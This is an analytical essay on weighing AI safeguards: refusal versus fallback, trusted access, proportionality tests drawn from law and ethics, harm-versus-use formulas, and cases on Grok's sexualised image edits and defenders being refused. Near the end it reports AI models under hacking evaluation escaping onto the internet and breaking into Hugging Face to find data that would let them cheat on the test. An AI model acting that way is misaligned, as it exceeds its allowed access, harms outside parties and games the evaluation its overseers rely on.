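A developer can compare refusal with fallback fairly by using the same classifier and threshold for both, so that they respond to the same flagged requests. Fallback is then usually less restrictive, as the tests of Fable 5 with and without fallback showed.

Whether falling back to a weaker model protects as well as refusing depends on what the weaker model gives an attacker. If the flaw in the login page is too subtle for the weaker model to find, the attacker gets no more than he would from a refusal. If the flaw is obvious, the weaker model will find it, but so would other tools he can already use. In both cases fallback is about as effective as refusal, so refusing the request is more restrictive than necessary.

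The difficult cases are flaws that the weaker model might find but this attacker could not have found any other way. Refusal then protects better, and the test no longer settles which safeguard to choose. A developer can check how often this happens by sending harmful requests to the fallback model and comparing its answers with what is available elsewhere. The check should include attempts to get around the weaker model's own safeguards, since the developer now relies on those instead of refusal.

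The argument that help is available elsewhere can fail when every developer relies on it. Three developers could each decide to answer a request because the other two would, and each would be right that refusing alone achieves nothing. But if all three refused, the attacker might get no help at all. Whether fallback is equally effective can therefore depend on whether one considers a single developer or the whole industry.

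Fallback is also clearly milder than refusal only if the user knows about it. An engineer who gets a weak answer without being told may conclude that her login page is safe, whereas a refusal would have led her to look elsewhere.

### A blanket block or trusted access?

In an invented example, 1,000 security engineers and 10 attackers want detailed help finding flaws. Under a blanket block, the developer refuses all of them. With trusted access, the developer verifies 800 of the engineers and lets them through, along with one attacker who has stolen a verified account.

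Trusted access is far less restrictive than the block, but it stops nine attackers and the block stops ten, so the block passes the least-restrictive-means test. This result is odd because 800 people lose a useful tool to stop one more attacker, who might not have succeeded. The block might still be the right choice if that attacker could shut down a hospital, but the developer would have to justify it by weighing the harm prevented against the loss to users, and could not claim that it was the only option. If monitoring of verified accounts caught that attacker before he did any damage, the two options would protect equally well and the block would fail the test.

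Childress and colleagues discuss a similar choice in screening for disease. They favour screening selected groups over screening everyone, and voluntary programmes over compulsory ones, whenever the gentler programme will achieve the goal. They reject screening everyone for HIV but consider compulsory screening of donated blood easy to justify. They add that screening individuals may be justified when those individuals could expose others to infection and the others can't protect themselves. Patients also can't protect themselves from an attacker who gets in through a hospital's login page, which supports checking the identity of people who want the most dangerous kinds of help.

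Unlike a blanket block, an identity check requires users to give up some privacy, but the developer doesn't make anyone apply. An engineer who prefers not to reveal her identity is no worse off than she was under the block, and one who applies presumably thinks the access is worth it. The exceptions are honest applicants who spend time applying and hand over their documents, only to be turned down, and employees whose company insists that they apply.

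### From states to companies

Constitutional rights mainly restrain governments, so it isn't clear that any of this applies to a company. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tries to answer that question for social media in *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* (2025). The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce certain risks through measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but doesn't define those words.

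The Board proposes to interpret them using the test for restrictions on expression in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty. A restriction needs clear rules and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary and proportionate, which includes using the least intrusive means. The Board accepts that the treaty applies mainly to states. It links the treaty to companies through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok have all publicly committed to these principles.

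In a case about a post that claimed a cure for COVID-19, the Board set out what Meta should show in public when it restricts speech. A developer could show the same three things about a safeguard:

| What Meta should show | What a developer could show |
|---|---|
| Measures that don't restrict speech would not achieve the aim | Monitoring accounts while answering every request would not be enough |
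| The company chose the least intrusive of the measures that do restrict speech | Where it refuses, fallback or trusted access would protect less |
| The measure helps and isn't counterproductive | The safeguard stops harmful requests that the other safeguards would have let through |

The Board found that Meta had failed the test because it removed the post without explaining why removal was the least intrusive option.

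In other cases the Board has compared the options itself. In a case about an altered video of President Biden, it said that Meta can usually prevent harm from such videos by labeling them instead of removing them. In a case about caricatures of Black people, most members thought that labels and warning screens would not protect people against the cumulative effect of many such posts. A minority saw too little evidence that the post contributed to that harm. Both groups accepted the same test but disagreed about the evidence of harm.

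The Board also wants companies to examine individual cases as well as the whole system, because a policy that is proportionate on average can still be disproportionate in a particular case. If a classifier refuses 0.1% of all harmless requests, for example, its developer would need to look at what happens to a virologist who asks it fifty questions. Few companies seem to examine cases this way. The Board read the platforms' risk reports and the audits of them, and found that they focused more on whether measures were effective than on whether they were proportionate.

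Model outputs are only partly comparable to posts. Labeling a misleading video changes how people interpret it, which is often enough to prevent the harm, but a label would not stop an attacker from using working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network. An AI developer's milder options have to change what the attacker receives or who receives it, so it is harder for them to be as effective as stricter ones.

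### Restriction has several dimensions

One objection is that "least restrictive" has no clear meaning when safeguards burden users in different ways. Allen and Selgelid imagine a 20% tax on large sugary drinks only in the poorest areas, and a nationwide ban on them that prevents obesity equally well. The tax leaves people freer, but it puts the burden on those who are worst off. If fairness counts as well as liberty, the ban may be the less infringing policy.

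Safeguards raise the same problem. Storing conversations for 30 days reduces users' privacy, while blocking more requests leaves more of them unanswered. The test still works if one option is no worse in any dimension and better in at least one. Otherwise, the developer has to weigh one kind of loss against another to decide which safeguard is less restrictive, and the test doesn't specify how. If the total losses are equal, there is no least restrictive option. Allen and Selgelid add that always breaking such ties in favour of liberty over other values would be arbitrary.

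Alexy answers that judges can compare different kinds of loss from the common standpoint of the constitution, so what looks like incommensurability is really disagreement. This is less help to a developer, which has no constitution in Alexy's sense. A developer can sometimes let users decide for themselves, as when Fable 5 users choose whether a flagged request goes to a weaker model or pauses the conversation. That works if the downsides fall only on the person choosing, but it can't settle whether the false positives should fall on programmers or virologists.

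### A milder option can always be imagined

Another objection is that no safeguard could ever qualify as the least restrictive, because somebody can always suggest a gentler one that might work as well. Allen and Selgelid discuss a dispute of this kind over bans on trans fats. David Resnik argued that the bans might be unnecessary because education and labelling might do as much for public health. James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that waiting to find out would very probably lead to deaths.

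Courts deal with untested alternatives by assigning the burden of proof. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires it to be clearly established "in every respect" that an alternative is equally effective. It therefore rejected masks and distancing rules as a replacement for the limits on meetings, because there was no reliable evidence that they would reduce infections as much. Under American strict scrutiny, the government has to show that the milder alternative would be less effective.

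When the evidence is noisy, these rules lead to opposite results. Suppose a strict classifier had one serious failure in testing and a milder one had two, too few failures to tell which is more robust. The German rule would let the developer keep the strict classifier, because nobody has established that the milder one protects equally well. The American rule would require a switch, because the developer can't show that the milder one is worse.

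Childress and colleagues expect whoever favours the coercive policy to justify it, but ask only for a good-faith belief backed by reasons. They don't usually expect officials to try the alternatives first. Allen and Selgelid object to placing the burden of justification on either side by default. They argue that a delay that leaves people unprotected has drawbacks that need justifying, just as a restriction does, and that someone who proposes an alternative should offer evidence that it works.

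The German rule seems too lenient for AI developers. Borowski attributes the leeway that courts give legislatures partly to the legislatures' democratic legitimacy, which a company doesn't have. A developer also controls the evidence, because it can measure how well fallback would have worked in place of refusals and users can't.

A developer could reasonably start with the stricter safeguard when the possible harm is severe and the evidence is thin, and then test the milder one. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about whether a measure works at all. The longer a law stays in force, the less the legislature may rely on its original uncertain forecast, if it could have obtained better evidence. The court upheld the emergency brake partly because it lasted only a few months.

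Legal scholars haven't agreed on whether necessity requires a less intrusive measure or the least intrusive one, a question that *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025) examines. A developer can't test every possible safeguard, but it can compare its own with those that other companies already use and those it could build without much delay.

### Companies don't owe users what states owe citizens

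A private developer can choose what to sell, and users who dislike its safeguards can go elsewhere. Childress and colleagues agree that private groups often have more freedom than governments because they don't have to justify their actions to the political public. But private groups still have to respect people's autonomy and privacy and be open about conflicts of interest.

If fallback protects as well as refusal and leaves nobody else worse off, refusing the engineer harms her and helps no one. This core part of the test gives the developer a reason to use fallback even if she has no right to an answer. The objection is stronger when the milder safeguard protects less, because the developer must then decide how much risk to accept for the sake of its users, and a company may owe them less than a state owes its citizens.

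The developer's own costs complicate the choice. Fallback requires it to keep a second model running, while a refusal costs almost nothing. The developer may weigh that expense, since it is a further cost of the kind in Alexy's footnote. The Oversight Board points out that the Digital Services Act also takes a provider's economic capacity into account. A developer that refuses requests because fallback is too expensive should say so rather than claim that safety requires the refusal.

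Some restrictions aren't meant for safety, such as Fable 5's block on help with developing competing models. The Board is still working out when a platform may restrict speech for reasons related to its service rather than the public interests in the treaty. Its starting position is that the platform should explain such restrictions clearly in its policies, consider what users reasonably expect from the service and still choose the least intrusive means. By that standard, a developer should at least tell customers when it has blocked a request for commercial reasons, so that they don't mistake the block for a safety measure.

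## How should harm to third parties be weighed against costs to users?

When a milder safeguard protects third parties less than a stricter one, someone has to decide how much users should lose to make other people safer. That decision should depend on how much each side stands to lose and on who agreed to run the risk.

### Risks people take and risks they impose

Suppose one user asks a model how many days he can go without food, and another asks how to get past a hospital's login page. If the model refuses, neither gets an answer. But the first user endangers only himself and may have decided that the risk is worth taking, while the second wants the records of patients who haven't agreed to any risk.

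John Stuart Mill based *On Liberty* (1859) on the difference between harm to others and harm to oneself. His harm principle holds that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to force him. Mill made an exception for ignorance. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

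The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism, which he accepts, allows interference with a dangerous choice that isn't really voluntary, for example because the person is misinformed or panicking. It also allows a short delay to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides informed and free choices, and Feinberg rejects it. On his view, a developer could have its model question or warn the man who wants to fast, but would need some other reason to have it refuse an adult who understood the risk.

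Only the consent of the people endangered could excuse an attack. A hospital, for example, gives that consent when it hires someone to test its security. When a trusted access programme asks a security tester for proof of authorization, it is checking whether the third party has consented.

The harm principle justifies blocking attackers, but a safeguard also blocks engineers who endanger nobody. Mill faced the same problem with poisons, which people buy for many innocent purposes and occasionally for murder. He rejected requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because this would make honest purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He proposed instead that the seller record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that the police could trace a murderer.

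Mill wanted poison sellers to record their buyers rather than refuse them, which in modern terms is monitoring and an identity check. That works when punishment deters people and the worst outcome is a single murder. A register may not deter an attacker in another country, and it does nothing for the victims of a mass poisoning. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg argues that the graver a possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the law may prohibit the conduct, and the more useful the conduct, the more risk is reasonable. Applying this to a classifier requires numerical estimates.

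### Harm that neither side pays for

Economists call a loss that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. When an attacker pays for a model and uses it to break into a hospital, the developer and the attacker both benefit from the sale, but the hospital and its patients bear a loss that the price doesn't include.

Honest users also have little reason to demand protection for third parties. An engineer choosing between two models will notice which one refuses her more often, but she won't see the people those refusals protected. A developer that tightens its safeguards can therefore lose customers to a competitor, while the people it protects have no way to reward it. Left to themselves, users and developers will tend to undervalue protection.

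This is only a tendency, because lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity make the developer bear some of the harm. Occasionally the developer bears too much of it, since one widely reported misuse can hurt a company more than thousands of unreported lost answers. Harmless use can also benefit outsiders. Anderljung and Hazell point out that restricting academics' access to leading models would reduce society's ability to scrutinise those models. Preventing misuse can have wide benefits too. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it.

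### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell combine these considerations in a formula that compares a restriction's effect on misuse with its effect on use. It multiplies a Value Ratio by a Targetedness Ratio:

$$\text{Value Ratio} = \frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

$$\text{Targetedness Ratio} = \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on uses}}$$

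The Value Ratio compares all the harm from misuse with all the good from use, including the effects on outsiders. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much harder the safeguard hits misuse than use. (One sentence in the paper defines targetedness the other way up, as the percentage loss of use divided by the percentage loss of misuse. Clumsier safeguards would then score higher, so the printed equation must be the intended version.)

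Classifier B from the earlier example handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It stops 90 of the harmful ones and refuses 1,000 harmless ones. Let $h$ be the average harm of one misuse, measured in lost harmless answers, so that $h = 50$ means a misuse is as bad as 50 harmless requests going unanswered. A refusal removes the whole value of an answer for attackers and engineers alike, so the last fraction is 1, and the formula gives

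$$\frac{100}{999{,}900} \times h \times \frac{90/100}{1{,}000/999{,}900} = \frac{90h}{1{,}000} = 0.09h.$$

The totals cancel, leaving the harm prevented divided by the value lost, which is an ordinary benefit-cost ratio. B is better than no safeguard when its ratio is above 1, which happens when $h$ is above about 11. C stops 97 harmful requests and refuses 3,000 harmless ones, so its ratio is $97h/3{,}000$, or about $0.032h$, and it is better than no safeguard when $h$ is above about 31.

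The fraction for average effects matters with fallback. Suppose that C sends flagged requests to a weaker model, so that honest users lose only a fifth of an answer's value but attackers keep a tenth of what they wanted. C then prevents $87.3h$ of harm, and users lose the equivalent of 600 answers. With refusal, C prevents $97h$ and users lose 3,000 answers. Refusal prevents $9.7h$ more harm but loses users the equivalent of 2,400 more answers, so with this classifier it is better than fallback only if $h$ exceeds about 247.

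### Choosing between B and C

C stops seven more harmful requests than B and refuses 2,000 more harmless ones. It is therefore better if

$$7h > 2{,}000, \quad \text{or} \quad h > 286 \text{ (approximately)}.$$

Suppose that $h$ is 1,000:

| | B | C | Change from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 90,000 | 97,000 | 7,000 |
| Harmless answers lost | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 90 | 32 | 3.5 |
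| Net benefit | 89,000 | 94,000 | 5,000 |

B has nearly three times C's benefit-cost ratio, but C does more good overall. The ratio is misleading because it averages over everything a safeguard does. Both safeguards make the easy catches, which need few false positives, but C also makes some harder ones at a higher cost to users. These extra catches lower C's average even though they provide 3.5 units of protection per unit of cost.

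A developer that always maximised the ratio would end up with almost no safeguard. A filter that stopped only the ten most blatant harmful requests and refused ten harmless ones would have a ratio of 1,000 and a net benefit of 9,990, about a ninth of B's. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff is suitable for deciding whether a restriction is better than doing nothing, which is the question Anderljung and Hazell were asking. To choose between two restrictions, a developer has to compare the extra harm that the stricter one prevents with the extra value that is lost.

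Ratios can also help a developer divide a limited number of false positives among several fields. It should allow more of them where refusals prevent the most harm per false positive. But it has to compare the next refusal in each field, because the average over past refusals can hide the same mistake.

In dollars, the threshold of 286 depends on how much a harmless answer is worth to the person who asked. If it is worth ten cents, C is better whenever a misuse does more than \$28.60 of harm. If the refused users are engineers who each lose \$50 of work, a misuse has to do more than about \$14,300 of harm for C to be better. A developer could easily misjudge the dollar threshold by using the average value of all answers when most of its false positives are requests from professionals.

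$h$ should also be estimated for the seven extra requests, not for the average misuse. Karne found that monitors mostly catch blunt requests, which the model usually refuses anyway. If the seven are subtler requests from more skilled people, they might do far more harm than the 90 that B already stops. But an answer adds little or no harm if the attacker fails even with it or could have found it elsewhere, so $h$ has to be the expected difference in harm that the answer makes.

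The same calculation shows how large the externality can be. Suppose that a developer bears half of what its users lose, through cancelled subscriptions, and a tenth of what outsiders lose, through lawsuits and bad press. It gains from installing C instead of B only if $0.1 \times 7h > 0.5 \times 2{,}000$, or if $h$ exceeds about 1,429. For any $h$ between 286 and 1,429, C is better for everyone taken together, but the developer does better with B.

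Giving extra weight to third parties seems easier to defend as a correction for the developer's known bias towards its customers than as a claim that patients matter more than users. A developer that gave third parties double weight would switch to C at $h = 143$. One argument for the extra weight is that patients never agreed to anything and can't choose who attacks their hospital, while users can choose another model. This has some force, but the engineer who loses an answer has done nothing wrong either, and she didn't agree to be mistaken for a criminal by a classifier.

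### When nobody knows how bad a misuse will be

A developer will rarely know $h$. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that $h$ is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 10,000. The most likely value is too low to justify even B. The expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}009,$$

which is high enough to justify C. Planning for the most likely case would ignore nearly all of the expected harm.

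Past misuses are a poor guide to the harm from rare disasters. If one misuse in a million caused a catastrophe as bad as a billion lost answers, this alone would add 1,000 to $h$. But a developer that had investigated 10,000 misuses would have a 99% chance of never having seen such a catastrophe, in which case an estimate of $h$ based on its records would be far too low.

However, using expected values for catastrophes has a serious weakness, because the result can depend almost entirely on someone's guess at a tiny probability. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman used a model of climate change to show that the expected loss has no finite value if the probability of disasters falls slowly enough as their size increases. William Nordhaus replied that this holds only under special assumptions. With a large enough guess, a developer could justify turning its model off. Compared with C, refusing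 everything would stop three more harmful requests and 996,900 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if $h$ exceeds about 332,300.

That figure isn't absurd for help with a biological weapon, but it would be for a question about a login page. A developer can estimate $h$ and set a threshold separately for each field, so that one guess doesn't determine every threshold. It should also count unlikely benefits, not only unlikely harms, since a refused request might, with an equally small probability, have led to a vaccine. When there is little evidence, a developer still has a reason to be cautious, because it can loosen a threshold later but can't undo a catastrophe.

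### Can many small losses outweigh one grave harm?

The calculation used to choose between B and C assumes that enough small losses add up to a large one. If a patient's death is as bad as a million lost answers, then refusing slightly more than a million harmless requests to prevent one death would be a mistake. Many people find this hard to accept, and philosophers have argued about it for decades.

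In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Thomas Scanlon imagines a man named Jones trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many people are watching. Each viewer has only a small complaint, and in his view these complaints can't be added together to outweigh Jones's.

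Alastair Norcross argued for the opposite view in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Lower speed limits would save lives, and the main drawback would be some inconvenience, yet hardly anyone thinks a government must keep lowering them until doing so would save no more lives. If so, we already accept that enough convenience can outweigh a death.

Limited aggregation is a compromise between the two. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes that smaller losses count against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. One test is whether a person could reasonably choose to avoid the smaller loss themselves rather than save a stranger from the larger one. For example, you may save your own leg instead of a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can, because you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

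On this view, much depends on how serious the harm is from the misuses B lets through. If the seven extra misuses expose people's records, the victims lose privacy, time and perhaps money. An engineer who loses a week's work has a comparable complaint, so the developer can add up the losses on both sides. If one of the seven shuts down a hospital and a patient dies, the complaints of 2,000 people who had to rephrase a question do not count against that death.

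Risk complicates this, because a developer choosing between safeguards can't know which patients will die as a result. Suppose that choosing B over C gives each of ten million patients an extra one-in-ten-million chance of dying. Each patient's added risk is tiny, about what people accept to save a few minutes. But the expected number of extra deaths is one, and if the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Limited aggregation gives different answers depending on whether it is applied to each person's risk or to the likely result. Johann Frick defends looking at each person's prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015).

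There is also an argument from risk against limited aggregation. If ten million people would each rather run a tiny risk of death than lose an afternoon's work, then forbidding the trade because one of them will probably die goes against what they all want. Joe Horton develops a more careful argument from risk in *Always Aggregate* (2018) and concludes that no form of limited aggregation can be right.

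This argument is much weaker for third parties. Drivers who risk a crash also get to work faster, but a patient who has never used the model bears a risk so that strangers can get answers. Unless she benefits in some other way, she has no reason to accept that risk. So even someone whom Horton persuades should hesitate to treat her as having agreed to it.

A developer should probably add up only losses of a similar kind, and count deaths separately from the inconvenience of rephrasing a question. If it does use a single $h$, it should state how many lost answers it treats as equal to one death. Outsiders could then object to the number, which they can't do while it is only implicit in a threshold.

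### Three legal standards that count bystanders

Courts have long had to weigh precautions against injuries to strangers. In 1947, an American judge, Learned Hand, decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was aboard. To judge whether its owner had been careless, he compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident, $P$, and the size of the loss, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

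$$\text{burden} < P \times L.$$

For a developer that uses B, the missing precaution is the step up to C, and the expected loss from omitting it is $7h$. If the burden includes everything users lose, it is 2,000, and the Hand formula gives the same threshold of 286. If a court counted only the developer's own lost revenue, the burden would be smaller and the formula would require C for less serious harms. Leaving out users therefore biases the result towards strictness, while leaving out patients has the opposite effect.

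Product liability depends on the product rather than on how careful its maker was. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A developer that used classifier A would have a weak defense, because B stops 30 more harmful requests and refuses no more harmless ones. C is also an alternative to B, but deciding whether it is a reasonable one again requires weighing harm against lost answers. It is also disputed whether a model's answers count as a product.

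In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft swerved into another car, and California's Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer. The court added that bystanders should, if anything, have more protection than buyers because, unlike buyers, they can't inspect the car or choose a reputable make. This reasoning applies the same argument from consent to liability.

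A third approach puts responsibility on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply it to everyone in the chain from developer to user. For deliberate misuse, they think the least-cost avoider may be the user, who chooses to do the harm. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest that every company in the chain could be liable for the whole loss.

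The user is often a poor target for the law, because reliably catching offenders deters people far more than severe penalties do, and many who misuse AI are anonymous or abroad. A user could easily avoid the harm by not causing it, but that doesn't help the victim if nobody can find the user. Of the parties the law can reach, the developer may then be the one that can most easily prevent the harm.

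All three standards share a limitation when courts apply them after the harm. As Curl and Rozenshtein note, lawsuits can leave out people who can't afford a lawyer and groups whose individual losses are too small to sue over. If a leak costs 100,000 patients \$50 each, the total is \$5 million, but perhaps none of them will sue. Even a well-designed liability rule therefore leaves part of the externality in place.

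### Grok and the people in the pictures

From at least May 2025, some users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to alter photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. By late December such requests had become a trend, and Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81% showed women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Many of the people pictured were third parties who had neither used Grok nor agreed to anything.

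xAI introduced its first restriction on 9 January 2026, limiting image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). But the limit applied only when a user tagged Grok in a public post. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reported that anyone could still use the "edit image" button on X, and that Grok's website and app still produced images for free.

Even a complete paywall would have been a poor safeguard for the women. It separates users by whether they pay, which is a very weak sign of what they intend. Payment details may make users easier to trace, which could deter some. But a subscription costs the same whether the subscriber makes no harmful images or a thousand, so it gives him no reason to make fewer. A charge meant to correct an externality would have to rise with the harm. The subscription money also went to the company rather than to the people in the pictures.

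On 14 January, X said it had restricted the harmful act itself by stopping the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to all users, including paying subscribers, according to the German broadcaster DW and Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, which include the United Kingdom, according to TechSpot.

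A geoblock depends on the user's location, which makes it a poor way to protect third parties who live elsewhere. It doesn't protect a woman in London if someone makes the picture in a country where the law allows it and the picture then reaches her online. The block on editing didn't have this flaw, because it applied wherever the user was.

The paywall also had a gap. X had said that only subscribers would be able to create or edit images with Grok, but the next day The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit them with the button on X. This finding does not establish whether the block on revealing clothing also failed. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, called the new measures "a welcome development" but kept open the investigation it had begun on 12 January.

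Of these restrictions, only the block on editing real people into revealing clothing was designed to protect everyone depicted. This judgement is based on what each restriction covered, because measuring how much each one helped would require counts of images before and after it. In June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada still considered the safeguards insufficient, even with this block, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026). The regulator's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) found that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy.

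The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended suspending the tool until the safeguards were ready. This sounds drastic, but the Misuse-Use Tradeoff supports it as an alternative to leaving the tool unprotected. A suspension stops every misuse and every use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and only the Value Ratio matters. If every picture of someone in minimal attire in the AI Forensics sample had been a misuse, there would have been 53 misuses for every 47 uses. Suspension would then be worthwhile if a sexualised picture of a stranger did about as much harm as one lost picture edit. If only a tenth of those pictures were misuses, $h$ would have to exceed about 18, which is still a low bar. (The sample covers the peak of the trend, so the share was probably lower at other times.)

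A working block on the harmful edits would be better still, because it would leave most other uses alone. Dufresne argued for a suspension partly as a way to get such a fix. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that he said a pause would give the companies an incentive to fix the problem quickly. They would then lose money each day they lacked adequate safeguards, whereas previously the delay had harmed only the people in the pictures.

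The companies declined to suspend the tool. According to JURIST, they replied that they had already removed illegal content and limited how people could use Grok. JURIST also reports that the commissioner has no power to compel them. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* notes that they accepted some of his other recommendations. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content and had made no finding on the Grok images.

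In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell expected filters on image requests to flag many more harmless requests than harmful ones. They were more hopeful about invisible watermarks, which would help platforms label or remove fakes. This advice suits Grok badly. When a large share of requests is harmful, even an imprecise filter will often be right to flag one. And although a label can stop a fake political photograph from deceiving people, it does little for a woman whose colleagues have seen a sexualised picture of her.

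Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening potential victims' defences, wherever possible, rather than restricting what attackers can do. A hospital can strengthen its defences by repairing its login page, but a woman can hardly defend herself against an altered photograph except by keeping her face off the internet, which would move the entire burden of prevention to her. According to Dufresne, researchers had measured well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour, and finding the user behind each one would cost far more than having the companies filter the model that made them all. The companies are therefore the least-cost avoider, even though the users acted deliberately.

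X announced its block about two weeks after the trend took off, which suggests that a reasonable alternative design had been feasible. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove a defect, although the repair can show that a fix was feasible if the company denies it. That rule didn't bind Dufresne, whom BetaKit quotes as saying that the measures should have been there "at the outset, not after the fact."

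His legal question was whether the companies had valid consent to use personal information in making the images. The users who typed the requests had agreed to use Grok, but Canadian law required the consent of the people in the photographs.

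## When does a safeguard itself harm third parties?

The women in Grok's pictures needed stronger safeguards than xAI had built, but safeguards can also harm third parties. If a model refuses to help an engineer look for flaws in a hospital's login page, patients' records can stay exposed to anyone else who finds one. A refusal may also delay a medical researcher's work on a treatment. Conversations that a developer stores for monitoring can contain information about people who never agreed to have it stored. Users who are refused may switch to models with fewer safeguards. The evidence for these harms is strongest in cybersecurity, but even there it doesn't show how much third parties have lost.

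### Software that stays unpatched

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial APIs. The team had to submit large volumes of the attacker's real commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* identifies the leading models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on its own computers.

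The third parties here were the people who depend on Hugging Face, and nobody has shown that the refusals harmed them. Using the open model, the team finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. A smaller company that couldn't run GLM-5.2 itself might have needed those days. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test commercial models on real malicious material before an emergency and to keep an open model ready.

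The incident also supports having safeguards. After testing them retrospectively, OpenAI concluded that the ones on its public products would have prevented the attack.

Hugging Face wasn't the only defender to be refused. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have met high refusal rates across the leading models. The work of models with looser safeguards shows more clearly what outsiders stand to lose. In November, OpenAI said that its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, began adding fixes shortly after receiving the reports, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Those fixes also protect Firefox users who have never used an OpenAI model.

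A company reported these figures about its own product, and they come from a well-funded project. An ordinary engineer with the same access would find fewer flaws, and attackers might never have used most of them. Nobody seems to have measured the harm from refusals, which would require following refused engineers and counting the flaws they left open and the attacks that exploited them.

### Treatments that come later

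The claim that safeguards harm patients by slowing medical research rests only on an argument. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, a safeguard that delayed it by a week would lead to about 19 deaths. But a refused question rarely delays a treatment by as long as it delays the researcher who asked. A researcher who loses an afternoon during a five-year project may still finish on the same day, because clinical trials take up most of the time. The argument is stronger when a safeguard blocks questions about a whole field, as Anthropic's biology classifiers did with virology.

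Published refusal rates are little help in measuring such delays, because they don't record whether a scientist lost any time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions on one biology test, while GPT-5.3-Codex, a later coding model, did so for 8.3%. That test covers the hands-on knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon, so some of the refusals may have been right. On the company's other tests, the rate was below 4% for every model.

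### Strangers in stored conversations

A hospital's security team that asks a model to investigate a break-in may have to send it records of who logged in, what they opened and which passwords the attacker stole. If the developer keeps conversations for monitoring, it holds information about patients and staff, who never accepted its terms.

According to Hugging Face, one benefit of GLM-5.2 was that the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it stayed on the company's own systems. This confirms that such conversations contain other people's secrets, but not that a developer has ever leaked any, so the harm to outsiders is so far only potential.

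Stored conversations can also protect the same patients by helping the developer catch attackers. The developer could keep this protection and reduce the risk by removing names and passwords before storage, or by letting customers hold the data themselves.

### Users who move to other models

Some users switch to other models when a safeguard refuses them. *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, reported that security researchers were leaving restrictive American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. After the Hugging Face attack, Aaj TV's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) described fears that safeguards would send more American customers to Chinese rivals.

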